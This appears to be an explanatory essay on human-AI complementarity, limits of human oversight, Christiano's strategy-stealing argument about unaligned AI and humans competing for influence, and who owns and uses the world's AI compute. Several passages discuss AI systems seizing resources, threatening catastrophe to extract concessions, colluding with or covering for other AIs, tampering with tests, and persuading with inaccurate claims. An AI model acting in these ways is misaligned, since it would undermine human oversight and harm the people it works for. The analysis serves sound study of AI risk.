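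The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and began with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. One of the graders called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

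The evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the text. Narayanan and Kapoor are co-authors, and the result suits their view that AI will change research gradually. However, they repeated one experiment with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the safest conclusion is that in mid-2026 agents were still much better at doing the engineering than at choosing the direction of the research.

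OpenAI reports a milder version of the same problem in its own work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents became more successful between January and July at tasks of several lengths. However, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. An intervention could be a rescue or a minor correction, so we cannot tell how many of these tasks would have failed without it. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. Even so, people at this leading developer were still steering much of the longer work, and OpenAI says they also still set research priorities.

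### Persuasion at human speed

Someone in a live conversation can't pause for an hour to think, as a researcher can after stopping an agent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes.

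The debaters had no AI help during these conversations, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. Later, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what the AI would have written in their place, but they still wrote their own messages. The experiment therefore compares people alone with AI alone, and provides only a little evidence about people who have learned from AI.

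On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did before coaching and 4.1 points further than they did after it. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they could fit more factual claims into a conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

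In a further experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. This is relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, although giving away part of £1 is only slightly against one's own interests. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had faded, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

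Nobody tested a debater who could send AI-written replies. Reading at 240 words a minute, she would need about 74 seconds to approve a 294-word reply. She would send much more information than a debater who typed, but she would lose most of the system's speed. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so we do not know how much the delay alone would hurt her performance. She could also send the replies unread, but then she would add very little.

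### One model with two scores

"AI alone" also has no single level of performance, because a model's results depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories.

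Longer reasoning does not explain the gap. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with the better software and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the simpler software. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

People can solve all of the games, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many moves they typically needed. With the better software, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. But the human testers had no scratch pad, code interpreter or AI system, so the equal-tools argument applies to this comparison. A person with Astra could presumably also get close to 99.9% by letting it play.

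### How much can one person read?

For people to remain in charge of AI systems that work this quickly, somebody has to follow what the systems do. A person reading 240 words a minute for eight hours without a break would read 115,200 words. Suppose one copy of a model writes 75 words a second. It would produce that many words in about 26 minutes. Over eight hours it would write 2.16 million words, enough to occupy almost 19 readers, and a hundred copies would need almost 1,900. Checking an argument or a program would take much longer than just reading it.

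The calculation exaggerates the problem in one respect, because people often do not need to read everything a model writes, just as the director of a large company does not read everything her staff write. Much of the model's output is intermediate work that nobody needs once the job is done, and the result of a long task may be a single page. The limit therefore applies to following every step, and it matters most when the steps themselves can do harm, such as when an agent spends money or changes a live system.

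People could also have AI summarise the output for them. A summary one-twentieth as long as the original would cut one copy's daily output to 108,000 words, which a very determined person could just about read in a day. For a hundred copies, the summary would have to be about 1/1,900 as long as the original. The person would then have to trust the summariser to recognise what matters and to report it even when it is bad news.

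The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues shows how this can go wrong without any dishonesty. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviews listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important, adding caveats to their papers instead of rethinking the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The stricter reviewers' rejections are weak evidence of good judgement, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

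Using a second AI system to check the first helps most when the two make different mistakes. Two systems from the same developer that learned from similar data may well overlook the same things. Systems that deceive their users would be a more serious problem, since a checker with similar aims might cover for the other.

A person can guard against some of this by reading a random sample of the output herself. If she reads 5% of it and the full output contains 20 items with a serious fault, she has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one item is faulty, her chance is 5%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a system is generally careless, but a small sample will usually miss a single disastrous action.

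Mechanical checks require less trust. A test suite or proof checker returns the same result however persuasive the system's explanation is, and it can keep up with the system's output. Someone still has to check that the tests cover what matters and that the system has not tampered with them. At the software company, the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise when AI reviewers took over much of the work, which offers some support for automated checking. This is the best available evidence for this reply, but it comes from one company, and a serious hidden flaw might take years to show up.

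### Which tasks still benefit from a person?

When a task consists of choosing an answer from information already gathered, a person adds little once the AI system is better at it than she is. The written medical cases and most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis were tasks of this kind. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams made such decisions worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the teams did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.19), but there were too few studies to distinguish this from no effect.

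Some of the losses in decision tasks may come from poor teamwork. Only three of the experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. People can hardly learn when to overrule a system if they never find out when it was wrong, yet *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) finds that most of the studies never told participants whether their answers had been right. Teams did somewhat better in the studies that did.

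In programming, tests can catch many errors, so AI can write most of the code while people concentrate on deciding what to build. A person who reads every change will fall behind a competitor who doesn't, at least until the competitor ships a serious mistake. In open-ended research, a person who knows which questions are worth asking and when to abandon an approach still greatly improves the result. In live persuasion, however, stopping to read and approve each message makes the AI system much less effective.

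The equal-tools argument therefore works best for slow tasks in which people have useful information that the system lacks. It is much weaker for fast contests and for decisions that the system already makes better than people do. It can also stop working for a task as models improve. The amateurs who won the chess tournament in 2005 would gain nothing from overruling a modern program, even if they were just as skilled at using it.

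## If people and AI had equal resources, would their influence stay equal?

Experiments on diagnosis or programming compare people and AI on a single task, but a long competition for influence also depends on what each side owns and how fast it can use it to gain more. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of the people it works for, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He asks whether people could then expect to decide how 99% of resources are used in the long run.

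People and AI with equal resources could keep equal influence if what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption is true. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources, and with AI systems working for them, has a comparable strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible" influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used, which requires no spying. The equal-tools argument compares the two sides' abilities, whereas Christiano asks whether each side would keep its share of influence.

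### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption, though he considers it a plausible default. The step from the assumption to a 99% share comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her game, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a fixed prize, and the shares always add up to one. The game is symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares.

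In Christiano's example, the game has 100 equal players, made up of one AI and 99 groups of people. Each group chooses its actions by the same method as the AI, with the same probabilities if the method involves chance. Nothing then distinguishes the players, so each expects a 1% share. The 99 human groups together expect 99%, whatever else is unknown about the world.

Taylor proves that a side with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average. Christiano's example has k = 100. With equal resources, k = 2, so the human side can secure at least half. But a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games, a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players cannot count on more than half of the prize. People with 60% of the resources would therefore be guaranteed no more than people with 50%.

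The proof also requires the larger side to know the smaller side's strategy, which Taylor regards as a major problem. People would have to copy the AI's general method of turning its situation into a plan, rather than its specific actions, because the best way to gain resources depends on a group's location and existing resources. For example, 99 groups cannot all build data centres beside the same dam. Taylor leaves open how people could copy that method.

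### Why the influence has to be flexible

Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to use it for. The argument requires flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI system that wants only paperclips, the field's standard example of a worthless goal, can start making them today. People who copied it step by step would end up with 99% of the paperclips instead of flexible influence.

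Christiano's claim is therefore only about the part of a strategy that gains resources, which seems easier to copy. An AI system working for people can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's argument, adds that people have most reason to fear this part. An AI system that controls 10% of resources and turns them all into paperclips wastes only 10% of the future. To take more, it has to gain power, and methods of gaining power tend to be useful to anyone.

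### When people cannot copy the strategy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build smart AI without learning to build AI they can trust. If every very capable system ended up with the goal of making paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. Even if people owned 99% of the chips, they would have no safe AI to run on them.

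This makes the example's starting point rather odd. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post in a comment, agreed that people would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and were not fighting each other. But he usually worries about scenarios in which nobody solves alignment and people deploy the systems anyway, and he expects unaligned AI to get most of the resources in those cases. The 99-to-1 world could still arise if developers had mostly solved alignment and someone then built an unaligned system by accident or out of malice.

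Equal resources can also fail to give people equal influence because people have bodies and changeable minds. An AI system could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people need, and people could not make quite the same threat in return. Christiano notes that people might also be able to threaten AI, since it depends on complicated infrastructure. That dependence is a serious weakness at present, because people run the power stations and factories that the chips need.

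A rival could also change what the owner of an AI system wants instead of killing her. If the system's goal is to do whatever she asks, a rival who persuades her gains the use of it and everything it controls. She could protect herself by avoiding conversation, but few people would be willing to do that. Persuasion may also favour some values over others, if a simple ideology is easier to spread than a subtle one. AI's success against champion debaters makes these risks somewhat more pressing than they were in 2019.

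### Threats that only one side can make

Taylor's proof assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If someone can destroy the prize, a small group may be able to demand far more than its share. Christiano gives the example of 1% of agents threatening to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% cannot copy this strategy, and he says he could imagine it being "a big deal".

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the assumption, gives a small example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* (2026). Two players compete, and at most one can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. The cautious player values the other's victory at 2, while the ruthless player values it at 0. The cautious player moves first and can gamble, pass or surrender. Gambling gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of mutual ruin. If it passes,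 the ruthless player gets the same three options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

If the cautious player passes, the ruthless player will gamble, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and an even chance is worth only 1.5. The cautious player can therefore expect 1.2 from passing (a 60% chance of 2), 1.8 from gambling and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. The ruthless player wins everything without taking any risk, although both had the same moves and the same odds. Moving second would not help the cautious player, because the ruthless player would gamble at once and leave it with an expected 1.2.

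The result depends on the ruthless player seeing very little difference between losing to its rival and both being ruined. If it valued the rival's victory above 0.6, it would prefer to pass, the cautious player would pass too, and each would have an even chance. An AI system would be in the ruthless player's position if it expected nothing from a human victory, but if it expected people to leave it a reasonable share, it would have something to lose from mutual ruin.

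One reply to Wei Dai was that the contest would be close to fixed-sum once researchers had almost fully solved alignment, at least for those who care mainly about resources in the very distant future. Wei Dai answered that rivals might use up resources in the race to claim more. He gave an example in which two players each own half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy, which is divided in proportion to what each spends on the contest. Each does best by spending half its holding, so they end up equal, with three-quarters of a galaxy each, but a quarter of the total resources is lost. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that such a race would consume more than a small fraction of the resources. They did not settle the question, which depends as much on the physics of space travel as on strategy.

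Christiano worries less about recklessness, such as using a productive technology that might kill everyone by accident, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose.

### Acting as one group

AI systems may cooperate more easily than people. If their goals are explicit enough to write down, several systems could agree on a weighted compromise and pursue it together, while people with vaguer values might argue about who should run the joint project. Christiano expects this disadvantage to be manageable, since people can divide the proceeds of a project and argue about their use afterwards, or let a vote overrule certain uses. They can also pool their resources in a lottery, so that one winner has enough to act on a large scale. Wei Dai commented that coordination could be hard even in the long run.

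Taylor's proof suggests how much people would need to cooperate. Her human groups act independently of one another, so people need to coordinate only within groups that have as many resources as the AI coalition. If the AI side has 1% of resources, each human group needs only 1%. If the AI side has half and acts as one, the entire human side must act as one too. An equal division therefore requires much more human cooperation than a large human majority does, unless the AI systems also disagree among themselves.

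### Should an AI system respect its user's mistakes?

Wei Dai's main objection, in the comments on the original post, applies even if people have AI systems that are loyal to them. A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it and keep control of it. But people make mistakes and often fail to understand subtle plans. If a corrigible system respects its user's mistakes, it will do worse than an unaligned system that plans without that restraint. Wei Dai compares the user to someone playing chess against a much stronger program. The player may know that her opponent is gaining better positions, but she can do nothing about it except let a program of her own choose every move.

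Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind. The user would tell her system to make money and ensure that she stayed in control of the company, or simply to acquire influence she could use later, rather than to start a car company because she had heard they were profitable. The system could find a strategy by the same procedure its rival had used, so it would not have to watch and imitate the rival. If the user had reason to think that other systems were gathering more useful resources, following her wishes would mean gathering those resources too.

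Wei Dai suspected that Christiano used "what the user wants" in two senses in this reply, narrowly when arguing that the system was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said he meant what the user would want on reflection, and the discussion ended without agreement.

Christiano's reply explains how people could keep up, but it changes their role. Unlike Barak and Edelman's human chief executive, Christiano's user sets only a very general aim and lets the system choose a plan that she may never understand. She can use the same strategy as the unaligned AI only if she can trust her system to choose that plan, so the objection leads back to the failure that Christiano considers most important.

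### How good is the approximation?

Christiano himself concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true". He thinks it is close enough to true that people can act as if it were, then study the ways it might fail. The assumption also gives alignment researchers a more modest target. They would only have to build a system that lets people compete on equal terms while working out what is best for humanity, not one that already knows.

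Many of his readers are more sceptical. In a poll attached to the Alignment Forum copy of the post, readers estimated how likely it was that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median answer among 23 people was 28%, and only four went above 50%. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that nobody should treat the assumption as established. The assumption is useful because it makes a vague fear more specific. Anyone who thinks that AI would overtake people even with equal resources has to explain what the AI would do that people and their own systems could not.

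Christiano also points out that a large majority does not have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something harmful. Taylor proves something similar for an artificial game in which the whole prize goes to the players who pick the most popular of many actions. If a majority secretly agrees on one of 1,000 actions at random, the outsiders can expect at most a thousandth of the prize. This result depends on secrecy, and Taylor suspects that a small coalition would find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse.

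If unaligned AI had only 1% of resources, people who noticed the problem in time could cut off its money and power, whether or not they understood its plans. This is probably the best reason for optimism about such a world. With an equal split, people would lose this option because neither side would have a majority.

### Losing once and losing every year

The last failure Christiano lists is that people want things other than influence over the distant future. We can easily work out the size of this effect if we assume that influence is proportional to what each side invests. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

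Suppose the AI side has 1 unit of resources and invests all of it, while people have 99 units and invest a tenth, or 9.9. The AI's share of influence is then 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. If the two sides had started with equal resources and people still invested a tenth, the AI's share would be 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Investing at that rate would therefore leave people with about 91% of the influence if they started with 99% of the resources, but only about 9% if they started with half.

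Christiano thinks this is a one-time advantage for the AI, and suggests that a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. Wei Dai found this too glib, since even a one-time loss could mean people lose much of the future's potential value. The loss may also continue year after year. Suppose both sides earn 10% a year on what they own. The AI reinvests everything, so its resources grow by 10% a year, while people reinvest a tenth of their income, so theirs grow by 1%. If the AI began with 1% of all resources, it would catch up in about 54 years.

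*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of two investment firms, one that triples its money every year and one that doubles it. The first eventually holds almost all the money, however little it started with. How long this takes depends on how fast the ratio between the two holdings grows. If the ratio of AI to human holdings starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 20% a year, the two are equal after about 25 years, since 1.2^25 is roughly 95. If the ratio doubles every year, they are equal in under seven years.

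| AI's starting share | Yearly growth in the ratio of AI to human holdings | AI's share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 2% | 6% | 49% |
| 1% | 100% | 24% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 20% | 71% | 86% | 99% |
| 50% | 100% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A delay does much less damage than a lasting difference in growth. If both sides start equal and can grow by 50% a year, but people spend the first year learning how, the AI's share rises to 60% in that year and then stays there. If people eventually copied all of the AI's methods, the AI could gain a lead from each new method but could not grow faster indefinitely. The strategy-stealing assumption amounts to the claim that any advantage in growth will be temporary.

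One reason to doubt this is that people have to check an AI system's work, which slows them down every year, as the software company with too few reviewers found. An unaligned system doesn't need to wait for those checks. But real growth rates rarely stay different for 25 years. An AI side that expanded quickly would run short of electricity, chips or customers, and people would have plenty of time to notice.

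### What would dividing compute equally achieve?

Dividing compute equally once would make the shares equal only at first. After that, they would depend on who acquired new chips and how effectively each side used the ones it had. An equal division also would not give people AI they could trust or make them less vulnerable to threats.

Giving people a larger starting share of compute also delays parity by less than one might expect. If the AI side started with 0.1% of compute instead of 1%, it would take about 13 years longer to draw level with a growth advantage of 20% a year, but only about three years longer if the ratio of AI to human compute doubled annually. Because the advantage compounds, each tenfold increase in the starting ratio of human to AI compute adds the same number of years at a given growth rate, whatever the initial ratio.

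Somebody could divide the compute equally again every year. With a 20% advantage, the AI side would hold about 55% of compute just before each new division, which seems tolerable. If the ratio of AI compute to human compute doubled every year, the AI side would hold two-thirds by the end of the first year, and people would then have to take chips from a side that had twice as many as they did.

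## Who owns the world's AI compute, and who uses it?

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those.

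The other owners have far less compute. CoreWeave, the largest "neocloud" (a company that mainly rents out AI chips), had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI had about 550,000. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total. Dozens of smaller neoclouds probably own much of the rest, but Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown.

Epoch AI counts a company as the owner of the chips it controls, even if others have a financial claim on them. For example, outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, and a company may have pledged its chips to a lender. Knowing who owns chips is also not enough to know how they are used. Google and Meta, for instance, use many of theirs to choose which advertisements and videos people see.

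### How to count somebody else's chips

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have bought, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from sales. Nvidia designed about two-thirds of the compute in the count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. For much of 2025, about half came from large cloud companies. Epoch AI splits the revenue between companies using analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024, and compares the result with each company's capital spending. The analysts had put Meta's share at about 11%, but Epoch AI raised it to about 13% for 2025. At 11%, Nvidia's chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta's AI spending was growing fast, which seemed unlikely.

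A company's share of Nvidia's revenue is slightly lower than its share of the chips if it pays less than other customers. Hyperscalers seem to pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do. If they make up half the market and get a 10% discount, the average price is 95% of the full price, so they get about 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the market average.

By this method, the five hyperscalers own around 60% of all Nvidia compute. Their overall share is higher, largely because Google and Amazon also have chips they designed, which Epoch AI attributes entirely to those two companies.

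The estimates can change a lot when better information arrives. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the organisation discovered in April 2026 that it had counted about a million H100-equivalents twice, once as Oracle's and once under "Other". Removing the duplicates cut the world total by 5%, which is enough to raise a two-thirds share to about 70%. A month earlier, new figures from Amazon had led Epoch AI to cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges whose top is typically about twice the bottom, and its totals still include chips that owners may have retired.

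Errors of this size could change the order of the hyperscalers below Google. They probably would not change the conclusion that five companies own most of the world's AI compute, which would hold even if their true share were 60%.

### Who uses the chips?

The five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026). He estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some were still in storage or in half-finished data centres. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10–15% of the running total. He called these figures more tentative than Epoch AI's usual work.

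Four months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave fuller estimates for the same five developers, covering research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
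| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. They would be 51% of 12 million, but if installation took that long, more of Google's and Meta's chips would also have been waiting to be installed, leaving their laboratories with fewer to use. "Less than half" is therefore still the best guess, but it isn't certain.

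OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the large figures because the company has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into a number of chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a very similar result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

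The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because its estimated 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors. The memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Both figures could be right, since Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and it uses many of Amazon's cheaper chips.

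Epoch AI had to guess how much of Google's AI compute goes to Google DeepMind. Google has said around half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI assumes DeepMind's work takes about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. That makes 46% of Google's running chips, but Epoch AI thinks anything from a third to two-thirds is possible. It calls its estimate of how Meta splits its chips "vibe-sy".

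The rest of the world's compute runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and research in fields such as biology and robotics. A good deal of it goes to recommendation systems. Meta attributed much of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos to AI recommendations, so these systems are worth a lot of money to it. But Meta could move some of the chips that run them to frontier AI, and apparently began to in late 2025. A company that owns its chips can reassign them in this way, while a developer that rents has to find someone willing to supply more.

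### How can a company lead with rented chips?

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, but Josh You considered them the two leading developers of language models in May 2026. Renting lets a developer use a data centre that it could not afford to build, as long as it has enough revenue or investment to keep paying. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

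That money bought access to a competitor's machines. xAI had built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own models. In May 2026, SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, with the computing power of about 280,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts the rent for both at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025.

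At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 provided about half of the capacity at xAI's two main sites. SpaceX could spare it because Colossus 2 was growing quickly, and its own AI laboratory still had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Even so, SpaceX wanted to build the best model, and it decided that letting a rival use some of its chips was worth more than using them itself. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

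Renting compute is less secure than owning it. Large cloud contracts often run for about five years, so an owner cannot easily remove a customer that keeps paying, but it can set a new price or choose another customer when the contract ends. Anthropic has started to reduce this dependence by ordering $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce them. About one gigawatt is due in 2026, equal to roughly 600,000 chips of the latest type. Those chips would provide almost 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI estimates Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. If they arrive on time, Anthropic will no longer rent nearly all of its compute.

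### Could two companies end up using most of it?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the running compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. In what he called a naive illustration, Josh You asked what would happen if two companies with a 20% share kept growing that much faster than the world's total.

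Their share would start at 20% and grow by a third each year, reaching 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five, which Josh You rounds to about 80%. It would pass 100% during the sixth year, so this growth would have to slow before then.

The result depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If the two companies grew only 15% faster than the world, they would have about 40% of its AI compute after five years. But the difference could also widen. Epoch AI's figure for November 2026, cited earlier, implies that the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate continued and OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their compute each year, they would need all the world's AI compute in less than four years.

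Other users will not readily give up their chips. Many have long contracts, so the two leaders would have to outbid them or buy them out. Google and Meta can keep more of their chips for their own laboratories. Demand for open-weight models may also be rising, which would send business to companies that run them more cheaply.

If the two companies overcame all this, they would hit a harder limit, because a company that already uses most of the world's chips can grow only about as fast as the world makes new ones. According to Josh You, continuing to quadruple would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which was almost 1% of world output and took most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion. He thinks growth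 on that scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

The money could also run out sooner. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that shares in AI companies fell sharply in late October 2026 as investors questioned whether heavily indebted data-centre operators would earn enough.

Ownership of compute might follow a different course from use, and there are signs that it could become slightly less concentrated. Nvidia reported that in the quarter ending in January 2026, its sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers. It is quite possible that two companies could use most of the compute while renting it from many owners.

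### What does the shortage do to small buyers?

AI companies measure a language model's work in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) informally estimates that in mid-2026 the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. Hyperscalers were on course to spend $770 billion on new equipment and buildings that year, but this was not enough to keep prices down.

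Josh You estimated that rental prices had risen about 30% by May. Asianet Newsable, citing figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that by late October H100s cost 35% more to rent than in January, B200s (a newer model) 120% more and H200s 160% more. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive, although chips normally lose value as they age.

Large deals show the same pressure. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU per hour. In August 2025, the kind of chip that Epoch AI presumes Google is getting rented for between $3.30 and $4 an hour on a three-year contract. The prices are not strictly comparable, because Google's deal may include other services or run for a shorter period, but Google's price is roughly three times as high.

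The smallest customers usually rent by the hour at the advertised price. In October 2026, the neocloud Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. This was its second price rise in three months. CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that customers who reserve large clusters for several months can get a discount.

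Renters can pay considerably less than advertised prices. In mid-October, an index of H100 rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A university group that needs eight H100s for 30 days would pay about $25,900 at Nebius's new hourly price, some $3,700 more than before the rise, but about $15,800 at the index price.

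The group could shop around or use older chips, whose prices have risen less, but it has very little bargaining power. In a single quarter, Nebius signed four contracts worth an average of more than $1 billion each, and a company that can sell capacity in such large amounts has little need for a customer who wants eight chips for a month. These prices don't show how many small buyers have given up on projects. For people who use a hosted model and never rent chips, the effect depends on how the model's provider rations its capacity and on its other terms.

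### Which countries have the compute?

Eight American companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla) together owned close to 80% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents that year.

China's share of just over 5% is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out chips that reached the country in breach of American export controls. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise China's share to between 6.5% and 13%. The top of that range is about half of Google's share.

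Chinese companies can also use chips they do not own. As of early 2026, American rules allowed them to rent advanced chips in data centres outside China, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is an Oracle customer. In China, they rely increasingly on Huawei. It has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of new AI compute, at least on paper, since American restrictions interrupted Nvidia's official sales. The United States later licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, though none had shipped by January 2026.

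Other countries are trying to build up their own supply of compute. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects meant to give a country outside the United States more AI capacity or independence. These projects brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia said the demand came mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Governments promote these projects, but companies generally own them.

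These figures don't show where the chips are. American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, and Epoch AI has not estimated the world's compute by location. A country can therefore host many chips even if none of its companies own them or decide what they run.

### Who makes the chips?

Anyone who wants a larger share of the world's compute depends on an even smaller group of companies that design the chips. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total. Google's TPUs accounted for nearly a fifth, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the rest. Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

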